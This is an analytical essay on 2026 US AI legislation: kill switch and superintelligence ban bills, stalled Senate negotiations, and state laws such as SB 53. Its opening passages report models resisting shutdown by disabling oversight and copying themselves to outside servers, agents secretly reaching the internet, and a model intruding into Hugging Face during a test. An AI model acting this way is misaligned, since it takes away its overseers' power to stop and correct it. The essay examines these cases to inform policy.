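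A model might also resist being shut down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in a statement in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. A model may be able to block a software command, but it cannot run on a machine without electricity. A good switch would therefore let people cut the power or the network connection through controls the model cannot reach. The bill leaves such choices to the department, whose technical standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary.

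An off switch is harder to rely on if a model behaves well until it has copied itself, or until people depend on it too much to turn it off, because nobody will use the switch before noticing the danger. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. The Lieu–Moran bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so with a similar delay in discovery, officials might hear about an escape a month after it began. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit is much better, but it is still long compared with the time software needs to copy itself.

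The bill might not cover the break-in that its sponsors cite. Lieu's office said the bill addressed the problems that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face had caused. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment, but the model was still unreleased. The published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill doesn't clearly cover it.

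This is a serious gap for extinction risk. The FRONTIER Act avoids it because its emergency orders cover internal use. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the Lieu–Moran bill, called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the danger of human extinction from superintelligence. That seems right. The switch is a sensible precaution against released systems that visibly misbehave, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a system much cleverer than the people operating the switch.

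### Why the switch attracted a Republican

When he and Lieu introduced the bill, Moran said "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," and described keeping control of the technology as a matter of stewardship. The bill is consistent with that view because a company could train and release any system without waiting for approval, and would lose little unless something went wrong. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, made the commercial argument that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects companies that can stop their systems to earn customers' trust and sell more as a result.

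The sponsors also had to answer the objection that the government can already shut models down. On 12 June a Commerce Department export control directive led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu replied in an opinion article that officials had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument" that left no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. A conservative who distrusts regulators could reasonably prefer a power with defined triggers and a right of appeal to one that officials improvise.

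Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would require even less. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 3 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

The kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, so from January he will help set the agenda of a Democratic House. If the bill lapses before then, he will be well placed to reintroduce it.

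### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders also talks about brakes, but he wants companies to use them now. In March 2026, he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon's post, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September.

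Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the temporary pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and the same as the one the European Union uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Ten thousand of the chips described earlier could perform that many operations in about 12 days, at a rental cost of roughly $6 million. The pause would therefore affect many more companies than the handful that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have in mind.

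The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned how to align a superintelligence, so companies could resume work before that happened or might have to wait after it did. It would also let politicians lengthen or shorten the pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for example, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republicans who objected to the agency's design held up the appointment. Opponents of AI could use the same tactic to prolong a pause, while a President who disliked the pause would have a strong incentive to staff the department quickly and write weak rules.

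Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also introduce licensing, but without a pause. The department would also monitor systems for dangerous abilities throughout development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

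### The ban and its definition of superintelligence

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, and no charter would lift the ban. A system would count as superintelligence if it outperformed people in most fields or at most mental tasks, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

The first definition was originally wider. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, it covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a human. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor might have used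 his statement as evidence against OpenAI.

A court could dissolve a company that broke the law, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Fines would probably not be enough, because a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions of dollars could treat almost any fine as a business cost. But penalties this severe may discourage engineers from reporting that a model has crossed the legal limit, since they might be confessing to a crime.

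It is hard to tell when a system would cross the ban's threshold. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on an engineer's blog, Ganglani (2026) argues that enforcement becomes "a forecasting problem" because the ban depends on a model's abilities, which nobody can measure before training. The threshold also depends heavily on whether "human performance" means that of an average adult or of the best specialist. The second definition of superintelligence, based on the ability to destroy humanity, is even harder to test, because no evaluator can let a system try. A company could also cross the threshold without new training, by giving existing models better tools or making thousands of them work together.

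This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, since American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Supporters answer that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits this argument to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. American competition law is a fair example of the first point. It has made "restraint of trade" a crime since 1890, and prosecutors have mostly reserved criminal charges for clear cases such as price-fixing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the government can prosecute a price-fixer after the damage is done.

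The better defence is that the department would see a company's plans before development started, so it would not have to wait for a superintelligence to appear. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Evaluators can look for these traits in existing models. But the traits come in degrees. As Ganglani notes, software that automatically tunes a model's training settings is a weak form of self-improvement, and a strict rule against deception could outlaw models already on sale.

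The department would have to turn the ban into workable limits, and nearly all daily enforcement would happen through charters and approvals. That would make the law usable, but it would leave most of the important decisions to officials whom a future President could replace.

### Stopping at home while others continue

The main argument for a legislated pause is that it would bind every American company at once, which would ease the fear of rivals that Coxon described. Voluntary promises are not binding. Sanders's office lists several, including Meta's statement that it would "stop development" and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and complains that neither company has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Some company leaders have since proposed slowing down together, and a law would remove the temptation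 for American companies to break such an agreement.

Casar's bill would not bind Chinese companies, and its pause would start immediately in the United States whether or not China agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and would include export controls in that effort. Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington the week the sponsors unveiled the bill, and Sanders urged President Trump to work with Xi on limits. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

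How much a pause would weaken the American position against China depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the pause. If American companies were 12 months ahead and stopped for 18 while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the American companies would restart six months behind. A six-month pause would halve their lead. Trump, who describes AI as a race, said that week that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If he is right, a short pause would be less likely to put the country behind. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause, so nobody can calculate the effect in advance.

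An agreement would also need a way to detect violations. Inspectors can look for the largest data centres by their enormous use of power and specialised chips, but a cluster of 10,000 chips running for 12 days is much easier to hide. Negotiators might therefore have to accept a threshold higher than 10^25 operations so that they could verify compliance.

Two other objections apply even if every country joins. One is that a pause would delay benefits as well as dangers. Casar said the bill would not stop all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Work on smaller specialised models could continue, but some breakthroughs may need larger ones. The other objection is that chipmakers would keep improving their chips during a pause, so the first training runs afterwards could bring a larger and more sudden jump in AI ability. Sanders's proposal to stop building data centres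 would reduce that danger, but at a much higher economic cost.

If the chance of extinction is anywhere near Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years, a delay of a year or two looks like a small sacrifice, provided it reduces the risk. A pause could reduce the risk a great deal if it produced a competent regulator, an agreement with China or a breakthrough in alignment, but it could make things worse if it simply moved the leading companies' work abroad.

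### Who has joined the ban

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support weakens the claim that only people who don't understand the technology want to stop it, but they are a few individuals at companies with thousands of staff.

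The Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the kill switch, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, so he evidently shares the sponsors' fear of a race but disagrees with them about whether the United States should stop first.

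Sanders and AI experts had briefed other senators on 16 September, a week before the bill was unveiled, but neither Roll Call nor Fortune named a Republican sponsor when it came out. Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. By early December, Congress had passed neither the ban nor the kill switch. If their bill lapses, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will have majorities in the new Congress, but the bill would still need sixty votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

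## Why the Senate negotiations stalled

Few of the members who sponsored AI bills in 2026 could schedule a vote on them, but John Thune could because he controlled the Senate's agenda as majority leader. He was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would handle it. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the bill most likely to lead to action that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and in early December Congress had still passed nothing.

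### The draft as it stood on 11 September

The senators had not published a text. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the draft for Reuters based on accounts from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would have applied only to the most advanced models. Their developers would have had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking such steps.

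The FRONTIER Act lists specific steps a developer must take, such as publishing a report or hiring a verifier. Under a duty of care, the law would instead set only a general standard, and regulators and courts would decide whether a company had met it. Congress would not have to choose the right tests in advance, and the standard could rise as safety techniques improved. But a company could not be sure it had complied until somebody challenged it.

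American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Someone is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the loss, L, is the death of 8 billion people, and a court values each life at $10 million, a little below the figures that federal agencies use. L is then $8 × 10^16, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify spending $80 billion on prevention. The amount justified depends almost entirely on P, the probability of extinction, as does the result of the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk. The formula works much better when there is evidence about P, for example when testers have shown that a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon. Duties of care are also usually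 enforced through lawsuits after the harm has happened, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

The power to block a release therefore mattered more. Rozen reported that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block models it considered unsafe, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials can block a model without going to court first, a model that helps people make weapons stays off the market while the company sues. The company may be able to release the model during the case if officials must persuade a judge first.

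The senators also described the danger differently. Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could aid cyberattacks or weapons development. These are mainly concerns about misuse. The draft's reference to catastrophic risks could also have covered loss of control, but if Cruz's description was accurate, the bill would have done little about the self-improving systems that worried Evan Hubinger.

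The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, which made it harder for Democrats to accept weak federal rules in return.

### From a promised bill to a standstill

Thune and Klobuchar got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call, but it never became law. In June 2026 Semafor's reporters found it hard to imagine a deal that year, given how much else Congress had to finish. In August The Center Square reported that no federal AI framework had got out of committee in either chamber. Klobuchar was more hopeful, and said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

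According to LaCasse (2026), people with knowledge of the talks said Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September was a large part of the motivation for the bill. It can't have been the original motivation, because Klobuchar had promised the bill nearly six weeks earlier, but it probably gave the negotiators a reason to hurry. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it as early as the following week.

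Cantwell had already raised concerns about the proposal on X on 9 September. She was not part of the negotiations, though Roll Call reported that she had given feedback in the past. On 15 September, Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup but that the question was whether the two parties could agree. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut".

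John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He planned to ask for unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control, because he thought nothing else was feasible in the near term. Since he is a Republican with a modest proposal of his own, his pessimism about the larger bill is hard to dismiss as partisan.

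On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill by then. Less than three weeks earlier, they had expected to introduce one within days.

Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and said this frustrated him, but he left out what the two sides disagreed about. Cantwell objected that a light-touch law would let the industry do what it wanted, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz thought Democrats wanted to give officials too much power, a complaint he made openly later that day about a different bill. The negotiations most likely failed because the two parties disagreed about how strict the law should be and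 had no time left to settle it.

Disagreements with Anthropic may also have stalled the negotiations. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report from Punchbowl, an outlet that covers Congress, that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill but that these disagreements had put the agreement on hold. If so, a company that publicly favours regulation helped to delay it. But it would be unfair to blame Anthropic on this evidence, because the report rests on unnamed sources and Newsquawk's one-line version does not make clear whether the company found the bill too strict, too weak or badly drafted.

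### The AI Safety Board bill and Cruz's objection

Democrats tried another route the same day. Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored the bill.

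The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, Roll Call reported. Companies building frontier models would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

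In the earlier example of a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, the board would have had more than six weeks to find the problem before the model's release. This clearly improves on the original FRONTIER Act, which let a smaller developer publish its risk report on the day of release. But like other rules tied to release, the change would do much less about a system that escapes while only the company's staff are using it.

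Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar. He complained that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". This suggests that in his own talks he favoured requiring officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model, though he did not say so explicitly. He also wanted any federal standard to address the differing state laws, and argued that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

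The complaint about haste was reasonable. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and he was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a markup, an amendment or a recorded vote. Warner said he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible, but it still created a board that would write binding standards for an industry, which is a lot to approve so quickly. The complaint about a closed process was weaker, because Cruz and two colleagues had been negotiating their own bill in private.

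Warner probably expected the objection, which let Democrats show, five weeks before an election, who was blocking the bill. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke for the bill, citing safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in the preceding weeks. Even if Cruz had not objected, the House would have had to pass the bill, and Speaker Johnson spent that day at the White House, where AI executives signed a voluntary accord.

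According to Belmore, the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills that week, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. On 30 September Cruz also blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that would let people sue over deepfakes made with AI. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, attributes this to a long-running rift between Cruz and Blackburn over AI regulation. Cruz was therefore not simply refusing to help Democrats before an election.

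### Few sitting days, and leaders who chose what to do with them

When Rozen described the draft, the Senate expected to sit for three more weeks before the election and the House for only one. A contested bill would have used up much of that time. Suppose Thune had started on Monday 14 September with a finished text that was ready for the floor, and opponents had used every delay that the rules allow:

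- Monday 14 September: he files a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill.
- Wednesday 16 September: sixty senators vote for the motion, and up to thirty more hours of debate begin.
- Thursday 17 September: the Senate takes up the bill, and he files a second motion, to end debate on the bill itself.
- Tuesday 22 September: if the Senate has not met on Friday, it votes on the second motion, and up to thirty more hours begin.
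- Wednesday 23 or Thursday 24 September: the Senate votes on the bill.

That is about half of the three weeks, not counting time for amendments, and the negotiators did not have a finished text. The Senate also had other business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that Rick Scott, the Florida Republican, listed election security and a budget among Congress's unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The budget was particularly urgent because much of the government shuts down if Congress has not approved new spending by 30 September, when the government's financial year ends.

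The calendar is partly an excuse, though, because congressional leaders set it and can change it, as the 107 House Democrats pointed out when they asked Johnson to cancel the recess. In the one week of House business before a break that lasted until after the election, the only AI-related measure he scheduled was a narrow bill on data centres. This made sense for a Speaker who wanted to address AI without regulating the models, because members could go home and talk about something their voters had noticed. Both the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill had Republican sponsors, but they stayed in committee.

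House members can overrule the Speaker with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 members sign it. But the bill must first have spent thirty legislative days in committee, and further waiting periods follow. That made a petition of little use for bills introduced in late July, with one week of voting left before the election. It would also have required several Republicans to defy their leadership in public, and only three Republicans had signed the September letter asking for urgent legislation.

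Thune co-wrote the bill and, as majority leader, controlled the Senate floor, but he did not commit to finding time for it. He said only that he would see whether it gained traction. A majority leader gains little by spending a week of floor time on a bill that might fail, especially one that the President opposes.

### The votes in the outgoing Senate

Republicans had a majority on Cruz's committee and, if united, could have approved a bill without Democratic votes. Cruz still treated an agreement with Democrats as a precondition for a markup, presumably because a party-line bill would have fallen short of the sixty votes it needed to advance on the Senate floor.

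After the November election, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) that his party could hold as many as 56 seats in the next Senate. Counting the independents who sit with them, Democrats had begun the outgoing Congress with 47. On those numbers, the votes each party needs from the other are:

| | Outgoing Senate (53 Republicans, 47 Democrats) | Next Senate (44 Republicans, 56 Democrats) |
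|---|---|---|
| Democratic votes needed for a bill that every Republican supports | 7 | 16 |
| Republican votes needed for a bill that every Democrat supports | 13 | 4 |

The bill needed seven Democratic votes if every Republican supported it, and one more for each Republican who voted no. If ten Republicans had sided with President Trump against any new rules, it would have needed 17 Democrats, more than a third of the party's senators. That many were unlikely to support a bill over the objections of Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible.

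Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar therefore had little room for compromise. Stronger testing might have won over Cantwell but lost some of Cruz's colleagues, while more protection for companies would have had the opposite effect. Some Republicans wanted stricter rules. According to Roll Call, Josh Hawley wrote in The Washington Post on 29 September that companies should have to test models before deploying them. But even with every Democrat's support, a bill would have needed twelve Republicans besides Hawley.

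### Committees and the proposals for a new one

The choice of regulator also determines which senators oversee it. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which would have gained new powers under both his draft and Warner's bill. Cantwell wanted tests at the national laboratories, which belong to the Energy Department and answer mainly to a different committee. Lieu's kill switch bill would give the work to Homeland Security, which has its own committees in each chamber. A chair who agrees to put a new regulator under another committee gives up influence over the AI industry.

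It is hard to judge how much rivalry over committee jurisdiction affected the talks, because senators rarely admit to it. Cruz gave substantive reasons for blocking Warner's bill, and they fit what he has said about regulation for years. But Warner, whose main post was on the Intelligence Committee, was asking the Senate to create a powerful board within the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction without that committee's approval, and almost any chair would have resisted. The choice of negotiators also caused trouble. Klobuchar led the talks for the Democrats, while Cantwell, whose position gave her more influence over the committee's other Democrats, was outside them and could criticise the draft without having to defend a compromise.

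Several Democrats proposed a select committee, a special panel devoted to one subject. In September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer to ask for a bipartisan one in the Senate from the start of the next Congress (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call later that month. Keith (2026) reported it in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* on the day the talks stalled. In the House, Ted Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders in case they won the chamber, Solender reported.

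Hickenlooper took up the idea in his 19 November letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the Senate Democrats. He wanted a committee with enough power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI, and wrote that it could "complement" the existing committees. He also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger feared most. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee with members from both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also promised to strengthen the existing committees' oversight of the industry and to move bipartisan bills through the Senate. The promise to the existing committees was politically useful because their senior members had votes in the leadership contest.

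A select committee could build expertise, hold hearings and, with subpoena power, obtain the companies' internal documents. The resolution creating it would determine whether it could send bills to the floor. When Nancy Pelosi set up a House select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who then chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, fought to protect his committee's authority, and the new panel got no power to write legislation. It held dozens of hearings, but the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce and died in the Senate.

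An AI committee with similar limits would help the many members who need to understand the subject better, but it would not remove any of the obstacles that stopped the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Members could even use its investigations as a reason to postpone a vote. Schumer's nine private forums in 2023 are a discouraging precedent because they educated senators without producing a binding rule.

### Waiting for a better majority or a disaster

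In September 2026 Democrats had a good reason to reject a weak bill. The President's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Democrats could expect a stronger position in January. If they did as well as Hickenlooper later hoped, they would need only four Republicans instead of 13, and Democratic committee chairs would decide which bills got a markup. No Democrat in the talks said they were holding out for this, and Klobuchar had been pressing for a bill since July. But the prospect must have made a compromise on Cruz's terms less attractive to her colleagues.

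Republicans had faced the same choice in December 2024, just after winning the Senate. Sponsors of several AI measures hoped to attach them to bills that Congress can't easily abandon, such as the annual defence act. Cruz and a few other Republicans kept them out, according to Axios (2024). One measure would have given a firm legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the government office that later became CAISI. It had support from both parties and from industry, but Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. He was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, so he had little to gain by letting the departing majority settle the matter.

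The election reversed the two parties' incentives. Cruz now had more reason to make a deal in the lame-duck session, because his party would be weaker in January. Democrats had less reason to, unless they preferred a modest law soon to a strict bill that Trump might veto later. Waiting helps Democrats pass a bill in the Senate much more than it helps them make it law, because overriding a veto would take 67 votes if all senators voted, including at least 11 Republicans even with 56 Democrats.

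Some members expected Congress to act only after a disaster. Warner told the Associated Press in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", as Stanciuc reported. Schatz thought the Senate should return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session. Some evidence supports Warner's view. Solender noted that large bipartisan laws have mostly followed crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed in the two years after the attack on the Capitol and the start of the pandemic. Waiting for a crisis might work for hacking, since a serious attack could frighten Congress without destroying the country, but it is a dangerous way to deal with the risk of extinction because there might be no smaller disaster first.

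Schatz's plan for the lame-duck session had not produced a law by early December. Senate Democrats instead spent much of November deciding who would lead them. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) described regulating AI as a key part of Van Hollen's campaign. By 20 November, they were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) again described the Democrats, who would soon hold the majority, as the party demanding action. Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup before January, but Democrats showed little sign of counting on one.

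Schumer won the leadership contest. According to Stanton (2026), in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, Van Hollen had advocated changing how the filibuster works, but most Democratic senators chose the more moderate candidate. A simple majority could lower the sixty-vote threshold, and Democrats will probably have enough seats to do so if nearly all of them agree, but Schumer's victory makes this change less likely. On 3 December he named Schatz as the next majority whip, who will be responsible for counting votes. If Schatz brings back the AI Safety Board bill and every Democrat supports it, he will still need at least four Republicans to reach sixty votes.

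## The dispute over whether federal law should override state law

Brian Schatz needs Republican support to reach sixty votes, and those Republicans will probably want something in return. In AI legislation since 2025, Republicans have most often sought preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California already has a binding rule on catastrophic risk, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027. Congress could build on those laws, leave them alone or cancel them.

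### Why preemption became the price of a federal bill

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can also specify in a law how much states may still regulate. It can set a floor that states may exceed, such as the federal minimum wage, which many states have raised within their borders. It can also set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal law does.

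Most AI companies want federal law to set a ceiling that states can't exceed, because they sell the same model everywhere and can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. The strictest large state therefore tends to set the rule for the whole country. Many Republicans also think that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. President Trump said in November 2025 that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The foundation, which favours free markets, expected that preemption would still need a compromise between the parties. It is almost certainly right, because the bill would need sixty votes in the Senate.

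This lets Democrats offer preemption in exchange for duties on developers that many Republicans would otherwise reject. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan built their bills on that exchange. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats who joined them, called for a bill that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

Many Democrats think it would be a bad trade to give up existing state laws for federal rules that an agency has yet to write. State officials don't want to lose their authority, and some conservatives side with them, either on principle or because their own states have passed laws to protect children from chatbots. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the September coalition letter, which asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. Illinois legislators of both parties gave the safety bill nearly unanimous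 support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They also may not stop certain employees from reporting a danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law, according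 to the law firm ZwillGen.

The industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act started out much tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the law still lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, a power that California lacks, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

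Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill that also requires an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). No other state requires one. Virginia passed a law this year that only orders a study of how private verifiers might work, and legislators have proposed frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

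| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Whistleblower and company disclosure rules from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
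| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

These laws are binding but mild. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in each day, which is about $1.4 million. None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. California also has little control over the quality of what companies publish. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, even though Musk often warns about the existential risk from superintelligence.

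The Illinois audits have a similar weakness. The company pays its auditor, and the law does not authorise any state agency to define a good audit, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The state laws would therefore do little by themselves to prevent the extinction that Evan Hubinger fears. But they do require companies to write down their safety plans, and companies that ignore those plans can be penalised, which is not the case under any federal law.

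### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The bill would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing.

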